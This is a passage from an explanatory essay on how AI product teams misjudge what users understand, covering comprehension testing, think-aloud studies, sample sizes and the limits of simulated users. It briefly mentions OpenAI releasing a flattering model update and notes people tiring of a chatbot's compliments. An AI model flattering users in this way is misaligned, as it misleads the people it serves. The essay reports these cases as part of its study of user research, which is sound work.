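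Several of these causes can combine. A team under pressure to launch may skip the user test that would have corrected its estimate. An overly optimistic estimate also makes the test seem less necessary, so the curse of knowledge could make the team more willing to skip it to meet a deadline.

### The cost of assuming too little knowledge

A team that worries about the curse of knowledge could overcorrect and protect people from things they understand. Removing the risky option in the example would help the 400,000 people who misunderstood it but take something useful from the other 600,000.

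Let u be the share of people who understand the option, C what each of them loses if it disappears, and H the average harm it does to each person who misunderstands it. Removing it is worthwhile if the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost:

(1 − u) × H > u × C, or H ÷ C > u ÷ (1 − u)

If 95% of users understand an option, removing it is justified only if the harm to each user who misunderstands it is more than 19 times the loss to each user who understands it. If 60% understand it, the harm has to be more than 1.5 times the loss. A harm five times the loss would therefore justify removing the option at 60% but not at 95%.

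Suppose a team assumes that only 30% of users understand an option, when 60% do. It will remove the option even if the option harms a confused user only half as much as removing it harms a competent one. In that case, the removal will do three times as much damage as good (0.6 × 1 compared with 0.4 × 0.5).

Warnings can also make users too suspicious. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer each made people less likely to follow good advice on at least one measure. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong but better when it was right. A notice that only makes people more suspicious will therefore help when the chatbot is wrong but do harm when it is right, and it will do harm more often as chatbots become more accurate.

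Extra prompts can weaken the protection they were meant to add. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic also reports that engineers at one customer, Gusto, were so tired of prompts that they were tempted to do without the checks entirely.

A well-chosen guard can protect users without blocking much legitimate use. Laughery and Wogalter describe a proposal for car seats that wouldn't recline while the engine was running, and for cars that couldn't drive off with a seat reclined too far. This would protect passengers who hadn't read the manual, and a tired driver could still stop, switch off the engine and lie down.

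## Research methods that show what users understand

Whether developers should remove a risky option or add a notice depends heavily on how many users understand the option, and developers can't find that out by examining their own reactions. Psychologists have tested the common advice to imagine the user's point of view, and it works much less well than most people expect.

### Asking people and imagining them

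*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on understanding other people's minds. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences. In a separate survey, 336 people each read about one such task, and about 68% expected participants to do better if they imagined themselves as the other person. The experiments showed no consistent benefit from this and, if anything, it made people slightly less accurate.

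The last experiment also tested the obvious alternative of asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree, on a seven-point scale, with 20 opinion statements. Before predicting, some spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the time asking their partner about the statements.

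| What the predictor did first | Average number exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 |
| Asked about half of the statements | 6.35 or 7.43, depending on the half |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.60 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. But those who imagined did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between the prediction and the partner's answer.

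People unsurprisingly do better after hearing the answers. It is more useful to know that people who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so knowing a partner's opinion on one statement didn't help much in predicting their opinion on another. Similarly, a team that interviews users about chatbot memory may learn nothing about what they think the share button does.

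Participants also didn't realise how much asking had helped. On average, they thought they had got 13.7 predictions exactly right, but they had got 6.2. Their confidence ratings were about the same whatever they had done beforehand. A developer who has carefully imagined a user may therefore feel as sure as one who has talked to several.

Predicting a spouse's opinions is quite different from predicting what strangers know about software, but the results fit Tullis and Feder's explanation of the curse of knowledge, that experts lack good evidence about beginners. When Tullis and Feder got students to rely less on their own knowledge, the students' estimates didn't become more accurate.

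### Think-aloud sessions and interviews

In a think-aloud session, a participant uses a product and says what she is thinking as she goes. Seymour and colleagues used this method in their study of Copilot, and changed the tasks after three pilot interviews. Each session then had four parts:

1. For about ten minutes, the participant got used to Copilot. The interviewer asked it about London's weather and then about the UV index, to show that it had current information and could follow a conversation. Participants could ask how to use it, but the interviewer wouldn't explain how it worked.
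2. For about half an hour, the participant did two tasks while thinking aloud. If she fell silent, the interviewer encouraged her to keep talking.
3. After each task, the interviewer asked why Copilot had included this information and these websites, and what else it might have returned.
4. The last 20 minutes or so covered broader matters, such as reliability and privacy.

The interviewer's refusal to explain Copilot mattered because even one explanation at the start could have replaced the beliefs the researchers wanted to hear about.

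Asking users to think aloud shows where they hesitate and which words they misread. If someone ticks "Make this chat discoverable" and says "so that my sister can open it", the researcher can tell that they misunderstood the option, which a record of clicks wouldn't show.

The questions after each task were a short interview about the participant's mental model, her working idea of what the system does and why. Such questions work best when they are about a particular event. Few people can define a context window, but anyone can say what they expect to happen when they open a new chat. Many of the Copilot users believed that the same question would get the same answer later if the sources hadn't changed. In fact, the answer can vary because the program chooses among likely words. People who don't know this have no reason to check an answer by asking again.

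Twenty interviews can reveal a belief like this but can't show how common it is. People may also read more carefully with a researcher beside them than at home. Someone asked for a reason will usually give one, even if she had none until that moment. Seymour and colleagues saved the chats so they could compare participants' accounts with their actions.

### What medicine labels can teach

A comprehension test measures how many people can correctly explain or apply a notice. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires one before a company can sell a medicine without a prescription, because shoppers may have nobody to explain the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to run the test.

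The company first lists the messages that people need to understand and picks those with the most serious consequences. It decides in advance what percentage of people must understand each of these. It then tests different versions of the label on small groups before the main study.

The questions should make people use the label. One of the FDA's examples gives a child's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons of medicine to give him. Another asks whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. Half of those who guess would get that one right, so the FDA recommends following it with an open question that shows whether people understood.

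The FDA wants the study to include people who read poorly. It recommends measuring reading ability with a proper test, because education doesn't reliably predict it. It also wants the company to exclude as few people as possible and to include people who aren't interested in the drug.

Researchers report the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences in who took part. The label passes only if the bottom of this range is above the target, so a label that scores well in a small study can still fail.

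According to *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, 95% of people in one study understood the dose of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days in a row. But people may do worse at deciding whether a drug is suitable for them, because they have to combine several facts on the label with their own medical history. The FDA warns that comprehension scores don't predict behaviour. Companies often test behaviour in a separate study of people using the drug.

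*An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* reports comprehension tests of patient information for 17 drug products, with 1,197 participants in total. Average scores were at least 86%, even among people with low health literacy. *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* describes a study in which 46% of adults misunderstood at least one prescription container label, although the instructions looked simple. The second study counted anyone who made even one mistake, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much testing improves a label.

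### A worked test of a memory notice

Suppose a company plans to put this notice next to its chatbot's delete button: "Deleting this chat does not delete memories saved from it." The team could test it as follows:

1. The team writes down what users should be able to do after reading the notice, which is to predict what the chatbot can still use once a chat is gone. It sets a target of 80%.
2. Each member of the team privately predicts how many people will understand, before anyone sees a result. The average prediction is 90%.
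3. The team recruits 100 people who have never used the product.
4. Each person sees the notice on a realistic screen and reads a scenario. Maria told the chatbot that she has epilepsy, then deleted the chat. A month later, she asks for job ideas in a new chat. Could the chatbot still take her epilepsy into account, and why?
5. Two people who don't know the team's prediction mark the answers. An answer counts as right only if the reason is right too.

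Sixty people answer correctly. The usual approximate formula for the 95% interval gives:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

The interval runs from about 50% to 70%, far below the team's prediction of 90%, so the prediction fails. The notice also misses the target. Even 85 correct answers would not have met the FDA's standard, because the interval would then start at about 78%.

The wrong answers can help the team rewrite the notice. If most of the 40 people thought that "memories" meant old chats, the notice needs a different word. The team should then test the new version on different people, because the first hundred have had practice.

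A second group of 100 could answer the same question without seeing the notice. If 45 of them got it right, the notice would have added 15 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 29, so it might have almost no effect. The FDA's label studies don't have a comparison group like this, but one would be easy to add.

None of this shows that the team's own knowledge misled it. With a prediction of 90% and a true figure of 60%, the formula for the curse of knowledge gives a w of 0.75, but that assumes knowledge caused the whole error. To check, the team could have outsiders read the notice and predict how many people would understand it, without telling them the right answer. If they guessed 75% on average, half of the team's 30-point error would look like ordinary optimism, and w would fall to 0.6 with the outsiders' guess as the baseline. Developers differ from outsiders in other ways,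 so a stricter test would be to tell a random half of the outsiders the answer and compare their guesses with those of the rest.

The test also makes everyone look at the notice, which the app can't do. To find out how many people would see it in normal use, the team could ask participants to delete a chat as part of another task and question them afterwards.

### Diaries, home visits and chat logs

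Diary studies can reveal misunderstandings that take weeks to appear. For example, a person who thinks a chatbot forgets everything between chats may discover her mistake only when it mentions something from an earlier one. Participants use a product as they normally would for a few weeks and write a short entry at set times or whenever something surprises them. The researcher reads the entries and interviews people about the interesting ones. Diaries can also show how feelings change, such as when people grow tired of a chatbot's compliments.

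But people can't write down a mistake they haven't noticed. Someone who accidentally posted a chat to a public feed might record only that she saved it. Some participants also stop writing, and those who continue may be unusually careful.

In a field study, the researcher watches people use their own devices at home or at work. This can reveal things that people wouldn't think to mention, such as a tablet that the whole family shares or a grandson who chose all the settings. Field studies are slow, and people may behave differently in front of a visitor. Malkin and colleagues used a lighter version of this method when they asked smart-speaker owners about recordings from their own devices.

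Researchers can avoid influencing users by studying past conversations. They use software to find likely misunderstandings, then check and sort them by hand, as O'Brien and colleagues did with requests to a programming assistant. Conversation logs can cover far more people than interviews can, and they show what people do on their own tasks.

Logs don't show what people believed, and they leave out anyone who assumed the chatbot couldn't do something and never asked. Asking users a short question at the right moment would fill part of this gap. For example, when users ticked its sharing checkbox, OpenAI could have asked a random sample of them who they expected to find the chat.

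### How many people a test needs

If a problem affects a share p of users, each participant has a probability of 1 − p of not running into it. The probability that at least one of n participants does run into it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of people affected | Chance that five participants reveal the problem | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
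| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

Designers often say that five users will find 85% of a product's problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that this holds only for problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only while the users and tasks stay the same. For rarer problems, MeasuringU's *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet* gives the same figures for five participants as the table.

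Small groups of test users also vary a lot in how many problems they find. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, and others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

These numbers matter most for very large products. ChatGPT had nearly 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so a problem affecting 1% of them would have reached about seven million people. A test with five participants would miss it 95% of the time. With 299 participants, it would probably turn up, but perhaps only once or twice, and the team might dismiss it as a participant's odd mistake.

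The formula also doesn't account for how severe a problem is, so an ugly icon counts the same as a button that publishes someone's medical history. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* argues that the formula works for simple counts of problems but can be highly misleading when frequency and severity matter.

A large company can use small tests to find the common problems, and then release a feature gradually while asking a random sample of users what they think it does. It can also look for rare problems among the people most likely to have them, though this works only if it guesses the right group. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group in which one person in five misunderstands a notice, and nobody else does. The problem affects only 1% of all users, but a test with five people from that group has a 67% chance of revealing it, and a test with 14 has a more than 95% chance.

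### Who takes part

The easiest people to recruit are often young, educated and comfortable with computers. The Copilot study's participants had an average age of 25. Online recruitment sites let researchers reach many more people, but not those who find the sites too hard to use. To recruit them, a team may need to go to libraries, day centres or disability organisations.

An overall average can hide large differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play customers who asked an AI agent to change or return orders. The agent completed 45.2% of the tasks for American participants overall, but 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For AAVE speakers aged 55 or older, it completed 33.4%.

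Age alone doesn't explain this, since the agent did slightly better with older speakers of Standard American English than with younger ones. A company that recruited a few retired professionals to represent its older users would have missed the problem.

The researchers wanted about 40 people in each group but found only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. In Nigeria, where their recruitment site had few participants, they relied on personal contacts. Results tend to be least reliable for groups that are hard to recruit. If 20 of the 100 people in the memory test were over 70 and eight of them understood the notice, the 95% confidence interval for that group would run from about 19% to 61%. To get a useful estimate, the team would have to make people over 70 a larger share of the sample than they are of the population.

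Children need extra protection in research. For *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading-test answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils' parents had consented, the pupils had agreed, and the researchers recorded nothing that could identify the children.

Disabled people can run into problems that other participants don't. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud for blind users, might read a checkbox's label but skip the caption that explains it, depending on how developers wrote the page. Someone with memory problems might understand a notice but forget it ten minutes later, so a test given immediately would miss the problem. Such participants may need shorter sessions, and some need help deciding whether to take part.

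### What expert inspection finds

A user test takes time and money. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) cites estimates of $10,000 to $50,000 for a study with five participants. A cheaper method is heuristic evaluation, in which experts check the screens against a list of design principles. The best-known list has ten principles, such as preventing errors and keeping users informed about what the system is doing.

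Zhong and colleagues cite early research in which individual inspectors found 20–50% of the problems. In their own study, five experienced evaluators together found 57% of the issues in one app and 63% in another. GPT-4, working from screenshots, found 73% and 77%. It was particularly good at spotting inconsistent layouts but struggled with problems that involved more than one screen.

That weakness is serious for these misunderstandings. A delete button can look fine on its own screen even though the user doesn't know she also has to delete a saved memory on a different screen.

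Inspection can also raise false alarms. Researchers score inspectors against a master list of the ways a design breaks the principles. This list may include items that never bother real users and omit problems that do. Zhong and colleagues report prompting GPT-4 to identify at least two problems for each of the ten principles, which would produce at least 20 problems even for an excellent design. They compared the model with human inspectors, not with users, so their study can't show how many of the model's findings were false alarms.

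Expertise helps with inspection. In the earlier research, three to five usability specialists found 74–87% of the violations, while five non-experts found about half. But someone who knows design principles may not know what beginners know. An expert could have pointed out that the caption on ChatGPT's sharing checkbox was small and grey without knowing how many people would misunderstand it.

### What A/B tests measure

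An A/B test with millions of users can detect differences in behaviour or ratings far too small for an interview study to find, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine a scenario.

The result can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a new memory notice makes people delete 10% fewer chats. They may have understood that deleting a chat leaves the memory in place and stopped bothering, or they may have misread the notice and thought their chats were already gone. The company could find out by asking a random sample of each group what happens to a memory when they delete the chat. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised broader testing since their failed updates, but more thorough tests of a model's behaviour won't show what users think a button does.

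### Simulated users

A company can also use an AI model to simulate the user, which is fast and cheap but can be misleading. The simulated patients in the medical trial did much better than real people, and more recent comparisons have found similar problems in other settings.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, who are normally played by an AI model. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then scored 31 simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched the people. The score covered how users communicated, reacted to errors and rated the agent, and how often the agent succeeded. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

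The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to try something else instead of complaining. They also rated the agent too highly. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, worse than many of the general-purpose models, though their small size may have put them at a disadvantage.

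Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can understate or overstate how well an agent performs with real ones. With real Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers was 60%. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's overall score by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relied on them would know least about users it may already find hard to recruit.

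Simulated users also tend to click in different places than real users do. In a first-click test, people look at a picture of a screen and click where they would start a task. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, had OpenAI models repeat 12 such studies, which had originally involved 3,431 people. The simulated clicks differed significantly from the real ones in 53% of the tasks. Giving the models detailed descriptions of the participants didn't help much, and neither did using a model that reasoned before answering. All three work for UXtweak, which sells tools for research with real users, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their results agree with those of researchers who have no such interest.

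### Models that know too much

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models how hard people would find questions from medical, English and college-entrance exams. They compared the estimates with difficulty ratings from real test-takers, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged only 0.34. The weakest models were close to zero, so some ability clearly helps, but beyond a certain point more of it didn't reliably improve the estimates.

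The advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, because questions that people find difficult are often trivial for a model. The term is reasonable here, but psychologists use it more strictly. The models received the correct answer with each question, and the reported estimates don't show what the models would have estimated without it.

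Telling a model to act as a weaker student had inconsistent effects. But when the researchers averaged each model's estimates across several imagined levels of ability, the correlation rose to 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1. Those correlations are still too weak for a company to use the models to predict which of its notices people will misread.

Balog and Bakken gave six models the same reading test as the pupils, who got about 69% of the questions right. They told the models to answer as a typical Norwegian child of 10 or 11 who might make mistakes, but the models still got 96–99% right. The more capable models answered less like children. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did.

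According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models struggle to "unknow" what they know. Developers have a similar difficulty. Limiting what a model can use seems to help more than telling it to pretend not to know. Balog and Bakken made a model pick out a limited number of facts from the text and answer using only those, as a child with limited working memory might. This brought its scores considerably closer to the pupils' scores.

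Some results are more encouraging. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested models on children's cognitive tasks and found that larger models matched people somewhat better on which tasks were hard, though still less well than groups of people matched each other. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), models that reason before answering had some of the same difficulties with deliberately confusing code as programmers did (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30). Other models showed no such pattern.

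Several researchers recommend using simulations to supplement studies with people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests using models to flag exam questions that may be unusually hard or easy, but not in place of trials with people. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) presents its simulations as an aid to early design decisions.

When a team tests a notice about memory on a simulated user, it may learn more from a failure than from a success. If a model trained on a great deal of text about chatbots misunderstands the notice, the wording is worth reviewing, although it might not confuse a person. A correct reading is very little evidence that someone who has never heard of saved memories would understand the notice.

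### Whether findings change the product

Research helps users only if a company acts on it. The FDA can make label testing a condition of selling a drug, so a poor result gives the manufacturer a strong reason to rewrite the label. An AI company that tests a notice voluntarily can ignore a poor result or repeat the test until it gets one it likes.

The evidence from AI companies on whether user research changes product decisions is mixed. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code after finding that most testers approved a dangerous command. OpenAI released its flattering update although some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off. These cases can't show how often user research changes a decision, because companies choose which ones to publish. Comparing similar decisions made with and without user research would give better evidence, but companies rarely publish enough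 detail to do that.

Timing probably matters too, since Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly involve users late. Testing a rough sketch with users could happen early enough to affect the design, even if the results were less precise.

Teams may also undervalue what they learn. In Eyal and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked their partners were much more accurate than those who had only imagined the answers, but no more confident. A product manager with a strong hunch can therefore sound as convincing as a researcher with data. A team can guard against this by agreeing in advance what it will do if the result is bad. For example, it could agree not to release the feature unless the whole interval is above 80%.

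In the earlier example of the risky option, the developers rejected a $1 million redesign because they thought 95% of users understood the option, when only 60% did. At the prices Zhong and colleagues cite, even an expensive test with five people would have cost a twentieth as much as the redesign. A test that small couldn't have measured the 60% accurately, but it would have had a 92% chance of including at least one person who misunderstood the option.
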